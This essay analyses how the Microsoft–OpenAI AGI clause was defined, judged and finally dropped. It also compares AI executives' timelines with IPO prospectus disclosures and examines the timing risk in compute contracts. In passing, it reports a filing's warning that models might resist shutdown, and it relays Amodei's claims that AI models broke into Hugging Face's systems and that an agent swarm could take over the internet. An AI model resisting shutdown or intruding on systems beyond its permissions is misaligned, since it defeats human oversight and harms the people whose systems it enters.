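### The $100 billion definition

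In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial test for AGI, which The Information revealed in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have to outperform people at most paid work and also be able to generate those profits.

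The profit test makes more sense as a repayment term than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first round, and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit. Under the profit test, OpenAI could not deny Microsoft access to its best technology until it had a system capable of earning enough to pay investors everything they were due.

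Microsoft therefore gained a good deal of protection against an early declaration of AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* pointed out the odd consequence that Microsoft might one day sell something equivalent to AGI that, for financial reasons, nobody was yet allowed to call AGI.

It is less clear who would have applied the test. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) says that OpenAI alone could decide until October 2025, and that Microsoft reportedly feared it would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model. This fear is understandable because the reported wording required only the *ability* to earn $100 billion. OpenAI's board could have relied on an optimistic forecast of future sales before the company had earned the money.

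### The date the profit test implied

If OpenAI actually had to earn the money, its own forecasts give a rough date. In autumn 2024, it expected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* reports total expected losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028. *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026* (Li, 2024) reports a forecast profit of $14 billion in 2029, which would be the company's first profitable year.

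Total profits would pass $100 billion early in 2036 if annual profits stayed at $14 billion, or in 2032 if they grew by half every year after 2029. The reports do not establish whether "total profits" meant profits after making up for earlier losses. If it did, the dates would be 2039 and 2033.

The Decoder has also published OpenAI's later forecasts, which are for cash flow rather than profit. The table below shows the same calculation for these forecasts, assuming that annual cash flow stays at its level in the last forecast year.

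| OpenAI's forecast | First positive year | Total passes $100 billion | The same, after making up earlier losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 (profit) | 2029 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Early 2025 (cash flow) | 2029 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Early 2026 (cash flow) | 2030 | 2032 | 2038 |

On this reading, OpenAI would not reach AGI under the contract until the 2030s. Altman meanwhile said that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and by February 2026 he had shortened that estimate to two years. OpenAI could have built superintelligence on his schedule years before meeting the contract's definition of AGI. Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* similarly concluded that Microsoft might keep its access for a decade or more.

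The last column also shows a weakness in using profit to measure technical progress. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $48 billion before its cash flow turned positive, and a year later it expected to burn about $228 billion. The implied date for AGI moved back by five years because OpenAI had decided to spend more, partly to reach AGI sooner.

The test may have mattered less than headlines suggested. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology up to a fixed date, which was earlier than any in the table.

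### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares but also has a stated public purpose. SoftBank and other investors had made some of their funding conditional on the change. Nolan reports that the negotiations with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle, which gave Microsoft leverage to reopen the AGI clause.

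OpenAI (2025) announced the result on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Much less depended on the verdict than before:

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| To use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
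| To be the only licensee, and the only cloud offering OpenAI's API (the interface that other companies' software uses) | Ended | No separate end date given |
| To see OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ended | Through 2030 |
| To a share of OpenAI's revenue | Ended | No end date given |

OpenAI added that it would make the revenue payments over a longer period, but it did not say how long. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train the leading models.

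OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, mainly because doing so would end its revenue share payments to Microsoft. These were 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030. If the share applied to all of that, a verified declaration before 2030 would have saved OpenAI about $40 billion that year. Microsoft still preferred a late declaration, although its 27% stake in OpenAI would have offset part of its loss. For every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income and gain very roughly 27 cents as a shareholder.

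The panel protected Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, but not from OpenAI reaching AGI without declaring it, because the announced process began only after a declaration. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide.

The companies did not publish the definition that the panel would apply. Four months later they referred to "the contractual definition of AGI" without quoting it, so outsiders could not tell whether the experts would apply the charter's wording, the $100 billion profit threshold or both. Computer scientists might be well placed to judge whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, but they have no special skill at forecasting profits. As The Decoder points out, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful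 term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to a contract in which billions of dollars depend on the term.

### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the October terms still held, including the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026).

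Those terms lasted another two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon Web Services would violate the existing cloud contract, and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm.

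OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a 20% share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

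Under these terms, the timing of an AGI declaration does not affect either company's revenue or licence. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early in exchange for a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through Amazon. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for payments that no declaration could stop. Technical progress can still affect the payments through sales, which accountants can measure, because faster growth would bring OpenAI to the cap sooner.

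The Amazon deal was the immediate reason the companies reopened the contract, but it doesn't fully explain why they dropped AGI from the payment terms rather than just amending the rules on cloud sales. One likely reason is that the clause by then mainly affected the revenue share, which the companies could easily give an end date instead. Microsoft's licence to models and products already survived AGI under the October terms, and exclusivity was ending anyway. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the change helped OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Prospective shareholders can value a capped payment ending in 2030 much more easily than one that depends on the verdict of an unnamed panel.

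The change also makes an announcement of AGI weaker evidence that OpenAI has met any particular standard, because an announcement now has no known consequences under this contract. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, he was free to speak loosely. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a declaration. Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 would have been just as sensitive under the October terms, because a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, which included models intended only for internal use.

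### Reports that still describe the panel

Some pages still present the October 2025 arrangement as current. Lockwood's notes, for example, still described the panel's role in the present tense in August 2026. They summarize the October announcement accurately enough, but the April agreement had made them out of date.

The April announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. The licence is now non-exclusive and the revenue payments no longer depend on technology, so a panel could not change either. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) and Exame both treat the matter as closed, and Exame states that the panel no longer exists.

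They are very probably right, but the companies have not published the contract, and the April announcement summarizing it does not mention research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to those methods was to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. If that term survived, the panel could in theory still be needed to verify AGI for this one purpose.

### Writing a contract that depends on AI progress

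OpenAI can leave its charter vague because it wrote the charter and interprets it. But two parties with opposite interests will interpret a vague contract differently, and a judge or arbitrator may have to decide who is right. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* said the debate over AGI would almost inevitably become a contractual dispute, because the agreement was so opaque and so much money was at stake. The companies avoided a dispute by renegotiating, which is harder for partners who need each other less.

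A workable clause needs a threshold that an outsider can measure, which the charter's definition doesn't provide. The profit test came closer, but its reported wording referred to the ability to earn profits, and even actual profits depend on how much a company chooses to spend.

The contract also needs a neutral judge, and it should settle in advance how the judge is appointed and what evidence the judge will consider. OpenAI's directors were not neutral, and although the panel might have been, the companies never showed how they would appoint it. The contract should also say whether either party can ask for a ruling, since otherwise a party that benefits from not having one can avoid raising the question.

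A fixed end date is the most useful protection because it limits the damage if the AGI threshold or the body judging it fails. In October 2025, Microsoft's most secure right was the one that ran through 2032 regardless of whether AGI was declared.

Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also depend on AGI. In February 2026 The Standard carried a report that $35 billion of the planned $50 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a public share offering. The filing that GeekWire examined confirms that the share offering is one trigger, but the public version redacts the definition of the other, so the role of AGI remains unconfirmed.

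The share-offering trigger is much easier to apply than any version of the Microsoft clause, because checking whether a company has filed for an offering doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Once OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has filed confidentially for an offering, Amazon must buy its remaining shares within four weeks, or within five business days of the public filing if that is later. If neither trigger has occurred by 31 December 2028, the obligation ends.

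Contracts that tie payments to ability can use a benchmark score, which is measurable, but a system may pass the test long before it can do the work the buyer cares about. If a five-year contract signed when ARC-AGI-3 came out had defined AGI as a high score on that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the clause within six months, whether or not it could do the buyer's accounts. A buyer would do better to specify the work itself, with an error rate, a price and an agreed outside tester, and to give the clause an expiry date.

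## Why companies state dates, and what they tell investors

Since April 2026, OpenAI executives have been able to announce AGI without changing what the company owes Microsoft. Executives at every developer have other reasons to name an early date, and some reasons not to name one. Their interviews and essays read differently when compared with the documents their companies give investors, who can sue over what those documents contain.

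### Motives

The most obvious reason to name an early date is to raise money. A developer spends heavily for years before its customers pay, and investors value distant profits much less than near ones. At a discount rate of 15% a year, $100 of profit is worth about $66 today if it arrives in three years but only $12 if it arrives in 15. An investor persuaded of the earlier date should be willing to pay about five times as much for the same profit.

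Announcing a near date may also help a company hire researchers. Those who can choose between laboratories would rather join one that is about to succeed, and they often take part of their pay in shares. The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial.

Stated dates can also influence customers. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It also warned that many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A client that is free to leave has more reason to stay if it expects its supplier's next model to be far better. But a buyer who expects AGI next year may put off signing anything this year.

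Some executives want to influence governments. Hassabis has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language for that purpose. He may well believe every date he has given, but the admission is a good reason to rely on his explicit estimates and ignore the urgent wording around them. Amodei spent much of 2025 arguing for limits on chip exports to China and against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and both arguments are more pressing if powerful AI is close.

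A company's reasons to avoid giving a date mostly concern how other people might react. Anthropic's filing listed "public backlash" and "sweeping regulatory responses" among the possible results of a serious AI accident anywhere in the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A date that frightened enough people could provoke some of the same reactions without an accident. Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The other deterrent is legal liability, which depends heavily on where an executive gives the date.

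### The "deep hype" argument

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a commercial explanation for all of these dates. It describes "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise, so investors need not lose interest, whereas ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. The paper argues that nine uncertainties sustain this promise, including uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, what it is, what it would be used for and how it would make money.

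Belsunces Gonçalves argues that executives present AGI as near enough to justify investing now and leaving companies unregulated, but distant enough that nobody has to deliver it yet. On this account, executives often change their dates to suit the next fundraising round, respond to competitors or keep looking like leaders of the field. Venture capitalists make this worse by encouraging founders to overpromise.

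The paper's evidence is a series of public statements, from Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to Hassabis's remark in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves shows that the statements differ, but does not match changes in them to particular funding rounds. Although its argument is about timing, the paper also wrongly places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training after a Senate hearing held that May.

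The dates companies have given only partly support the argument. If companies were looking to what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "an ever-receding technological horizon", their dates should keep moving back. Musk's have, staying about a year away. But Altman's and Hassabis's have come closer, so both men could be proved wrong sooner.

Amodei's dates don't follow the funding either. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* puts Anthropic's valuation at $61 billion in mid-2025. The valuation rose to $965 billion in May 2026, and his dates hardly changed. A defender of the theory could reply that a date one or two years away is ideal for every funding round, so it never needs to change. That may be true, but the theory would then predict both moving and fixed dates, which makes it difficult to test.

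Executives may also have changed their dates because the models got better. Funding and model capabilities both rose in 2025 and 2026, so a correlation between funding and dates would not show whether funding or better models caused the change. Forecasters with no financial stake in AI are a better check. If their dates moved in the same direction at the same time, fundraising would not explain much of the change in executives' dates.

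The theory is more convincing about definitions. A company that never specifies what counts as AGI can keep the promise open indefinitely and announce success when it chooses. But the theory doesn't apply to everything developers promise. OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026 had a deadline and a rough description, so outsiders could at least argue about whether the company had met it.

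### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September, while the company he heads was preparing a record share sale, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." We would not expect him to make that request if dates were only advertising.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That gives a window of March to September 2027, among the most specific forecasts he has made.

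His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which is the only step Anthropic committed to. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

The call for a slowdown goes against Anthropic's commercial interest less than it first appears. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. An agreed slowdown would help whoever was ahead when it began. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after his essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the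 Hardest Test*), so Anthropic may never have to make the sacrifices that the later steps would require. Some investors also take a warning that AI may soon be able to seize the internet as a sign that the product is very powerful.

Sacrifices a company has already made are better evidence. In an exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed several, including delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and a dispute with the US defence department. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these were substantial sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin listed actions that pointed the other way, including about $500 billion of computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

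Amodei probably believes that powerful AI is close. He told Big Technology in 2025 that he was "one of the most bullish" people on how fast AI would improve, and that he wanted to say so more forcefully as powerful AI approached. He has kept to that view whether or not his audiences wanted to hear it. It is much less certain that Anthropic would slow down to its own disadvantage. Neither point shows whether his dates are right, since a sincere forecaster can be wrong for years.

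Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risks. If developers took that time, his earliest date for powerful AI would move later, even if the research went exactly as he expected.

### What the law does to forecasts

In the United States, a company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus is the main part of this statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement gets an important fact wrong or misleads them by leaving one out. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

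Statements in interviews usually carry less legal risk. Investors who sue over one generally rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. They must show that the speaker lied or was reckless, and that the statement was connected with buying or selling shares. The rule also covers private companies, so OpenAI's investors could in principle use it.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection through a "safe harbour", a defence against private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A company can use this defence if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Even without the warnings, an investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false to win.

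However, Congress limited the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore could not use it for its prospectus, and OpenAI, which is still private, cannot use it at all. Alphabet and Microsoft can use it, but it does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case against any of the four companies.

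Courts still give some protection to a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Judges may dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. This is one reason many bold statements in prospectuses begin with "we believe".

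The SEC also limits publicity before a company first sells shares to the public. When Anthropic submitted its draft in June 2026, it published only a short notice under Rule 135, which permits little more than announcing a planned offering. Another rule lets such a company keep publishing its usual factual information for customers, but not forecasts. An executive can still write essays about public policy during those months, but a lawyer would worry if the executive used one to tell prospective shareholders when to expect returns.

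Regulators have found it easier to act on exaggerated claims about existing AI than on forecasts. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Delphia, a small investment adviser that had told clients and the public it used their data, such as spending and social media records, in a machine-learning system that picked investments. The SEC found that Delphia had built no such system. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could check what Delphia's software did. To bring a similar case over a missed AGI date, it would have to show that the speaker did not believe the date or had no reasonable basis for it, which would be even harder if the speaker had not defined AGI.

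### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. The section is long partly because companies routinely disclose risks to make themselves harder to sue if those risks materialize. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems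 of control as ordinary ones. Amodei's September essay is far more alarming than the filing, though it is far shorter.

Anthropic was confident about the effect of AI but vague about its timing. It said it believed AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", but "rapidly" could mean three years or 30. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that Anthropic cited an estimate by the research firm IDC of $22.5 trillion in cumulative economic impact through 2031, and suggested that it was probably too low. This outside estimate was the nearest thing investors got to a dated prediction of success, and it doesn't cover when AI will match or exceed people.

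The prospectus defines "Powerful AI" as AI that can "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The rest of the definition closely follows Amodei's essays. But the passages that reporters and Mowshowitz quote give no year for Powerful AI. The document may give one elsewhere, but journalists would very likely have reported a date for superhuman AI in the largest initial offering on record.

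In a risk factor, "may" can describe something that has already begun. Anthropic's filing said that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" and "may decrease", as quoted in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but growth had already slowed by then. Revenue rose by about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% in the third, which had ended 26 days before the filing. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic was hiding anything, because it could hardly have prepared full accounts to the required standard in that time, and it added the third-quarter figures a week later.

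Anthropic disclosed more about using AI to speed up its own research. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company warned this could make its models improve faster than its ability to make them safe. Anthropic also warned that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that people would struggle to detect. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds the next AI, as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. *When AI builds itself*, on Anthropic's website, dates that stage "20XX?".

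In an amended version of the prospectus, Anthropic came closer to giving a date, saying that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety precautions to what its models can do. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, found it highly alarming that a company would put this in a prospectus.

The sentence is about faster research rather than powerful AI, and "may" means it might not happen. But it is more informative than most of the risk factors because Anthropic had a legal reason to add it. A company takes a risk if it leaves out a development it knows is likely and important, and it gains little by alarming investors about an unlikely development two weeks before a sale.

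| Date in 2026 | Document | What Amodei or Anthropic said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Essay | Powerful AI in as little as one to two years, or considerably more |
| June | Essay | Powerful AI likely if current trends last "only a year or two longer" |
| September | Essay | A swarm able to take over the internet possible in six to 12 months |
| October | Prospectus | Powerful AI defined, with no year in the passages quoted |
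| November | Amended prospectus | Dramatically faster progress "may imminently" begin |

Amodei made his June statement the same month Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus. The statement was conditional, but "likely" is a stronger word than he used in January. The fact that Anthropic gave no year in October is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind. Giving a year in the prospectus would have meant making a forecast without safe-harbour protection, about a technology that Anthropic also calls dangerous, when investors were already eager to buy the shares.

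On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is in tension with the draft prospectus, in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, so ordinary shareholders can neither force them to hurry nor hold them to the promise.

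### SpaceX and Alibaba

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of its prospectus, or 14%, compared with 31% in Anthropic's draft. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its value depends less on AI than Anthropic's does, and the lower percentage does not mean it thinks AI is safer or further off.

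The listing changed Musk's legal position. SpaceX now files regular reports, so the safe harbour can cover forecasts he makes on its behalf, including a date for AGI, if he labels them as forecasts and points listeners to written warnings. If he just tells an interviewer "next year", an investor would have to prove that he knew it was false. It would be hard to show that he doesn't believe it, because he has given much the same answer for years. For someone planning around xAI, the forecasts in SpaceX's reports deserve more weight than his interviews.

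Alibaba's example suggests that fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason companies avoid giving dates for AGI. Its shares have traded in New York since 2014, and it routinely invokes the safe harbour in its results announcements, so naming a year should have carried less legal risk for it than for Anthropic. Yet its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave no year when he told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's foremost goal, or at the company's conference that September. Caution about a forecast that nobody can make well may be enough to explain why.

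### Comparing an interview with a filing

1. Copy the speaker's exact words, including any condition. "Likely if current trends last a year or two" is not the same forecast as "2027".
2. Establish the company's legal position on that day. A first-time seller has no safe harbour and a strong reason to leave dates out, while an established listed company has more freedom. A private company may have no public filing, in which case the filings of its investors and suppliers are the next best source.
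3. Look up the definition before the date. Search the filing for "AGI", "superintelligence" and "powerful AI", then for years and for words such as "imminently" and "near term".
4. Compare successive versions of the document. Lawyers reuse most risk factors, so a sentence that appears for the first time in an amendment usually tells you more than the 90 pages around it.
5. Find what the company has agreed to pay whether or not its forecast comes true, and when the payments fall due.
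6. Decide how much weight the interview can bear. If the company repeats the date in its filing, it probably believes it. If it leaves the date out, treat the interview as one person's opinion, and if the two conflict, plan on the filing.

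## What spending on computing assumes about timing

A developer's computing contracts are better evidence of what it expects than its executives' interviews, because an executive loses little by giving a wrong date, while the developer must still pay for computing it ordered based on one. But the contracts are mainly evidence of expected revenue, which can grow quickly without AGI.

### Ordering before the customers arrive

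Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a developer has to decide now how much computing it will want in 2028. It uses the same machines for research, including training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained how Anthropic decides how much computing to buy. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and its annualised revenue, meaning the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, was about $10 billion. At the same rate of growth, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei could in theory have ordered $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".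 Fivefold annual growth would bring in only $250 billion. The company would also fail if powerful AI came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

Anthropic ordered enough computing to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. So far it has ordered too little. Growing at a tenfold annual rate from $10 billion in January, revenue would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion, according to Bol News' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Demand exceeded capacity in the third quarter, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

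Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of how these guesses lead to profit or loss. A developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and plans to use half for research and half for customers. The customers' half brings in $150 billion, so the developer makes $50 billion. The computing costs the same if demand is lower, so on these numbers the developer breaks even at $100 billion of revenue. At $75 billion, it loses $25 billion but has three-quarters of its computing free for research. A developer may therefore lose money in a year only because it ordered too much computing, and it may have too little left for research in a year when it makes a profit.

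Patel objected that someone who really expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years would surely want to buy as much computing as possible, and that Anthropic's caution made more sense if it expected to wait ten years. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how fast customers would pay for it. He said trillions of dollars of revenue might follow powerful AI by one year, two, or conceivably five, though he found it hard to imagine that the revenue would not arrive before 2030.

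Amodei's answer is consistent, because a company that cannot survive being wrong by a year should order computing for the slower of the outcomes it thinks likely. It also limits what outsiders can learn from the orders, since he might sign much the same contracts whether his private best guess for powerful AI was 2027 or 2029.

### What a year's delay costs

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised. Suppose a developer of that size expects its revenue to triple each year and signs a take-or-pay contract. From the end of the second year, it must pay $300 billion a year for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it.

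| Growth | Annualised revenue now | After one year | After two years | Left after the $300 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | $68 billion | $204 billion | $612 billion | $312 billion |
| Triples, but starts a year late | $68 billion | $68 billion | $204 billion | –$96 billion |
| Doubles each year | $68 billion | $136 billion | $272 billion | –$28 billion |

In the second case, the developer triples its revenue in two years, which would be strong growth for most businesses, but is still $96 billion short of covering its computing costs, before paying any staff. Its revenue would have to multiply by about 2.1 each year to cover computing alone. If the developer had agreed to pay $100 billion for computing instead, it could have absorbed the delay.

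The gap might last only a year. If revenue triples again, it reaches $612 billion and the developer can pay. To survive until then, the developer needs enough cash or a lender willing to provide $96 billion just after it has missed its forecast by two-thirds.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption by recent standards. It requires growth of about 32% a quarter, and Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter, its slowest so far in 2026. But OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November.

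### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments in its amended prospectus, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the commitments run as late as 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so they are less dangerous than this comparison suggests. About $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months, which is close to Anthropic's current annualised revenue. The company had roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November.

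Earlier totals are lower mainly because they cover different things. The $518 billion figure that circulated in September came from a confidential draft and covered six partners. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding fixed minimums to upper limits and estimates. Even the $895 billion total leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more Google chips, and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed price.

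The contract terms matter as much as the amounts. The table combines the details in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) with the later Google figure from Hindustan Times.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google |
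| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

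The Amazon contract is take-or-pay, but it is flexible about timing. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up": if Anthropic has spent less than $110 billion by April 2036, it pays the difference. If it had used only $80 billion of services, it would owe another $30 billion and get nothing for it. Since the minimum applies to the whole ten years, Anthropic could start a year late and catch up, unless the contract also sets annual minimums that the coverage doesn't mention. The Broadcom leases are much less flexible. Anthropic owes about $32 billion a year on average for five years, and it can't make up for a slow 2027 by using the chips more in 2033.

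SpaceX's contract has the largest gap between its headline value and what Anthropic is obliged to pay. According to the prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times (2026), the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on the whole contract at the end of March, it would keep paying until the end of June. Its payments from December onwards would total about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the headline $120.5 billion.

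SpaceX takes on the timing risk that Anthropic has avoided. It plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Anthropic, which would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, could give notice within months. But SpaceX can also cancel, so Anthropic might lose the capacity when it needs it most.

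Tom's Hardware spreads Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts evenly over their terms and gets $103 billion a year. Without the SpaceX contract, the average is about $66 billion, less than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. These averages understate spending in later years, when suppliers will have delivered more machines, and they exclude smaller contracts, interest on the leases and all the company's other costs. Even so, Anthropic could meet most of its firm obligations if its existing sales grew moderately.

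### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and plans to spend more, sooner. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, but would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

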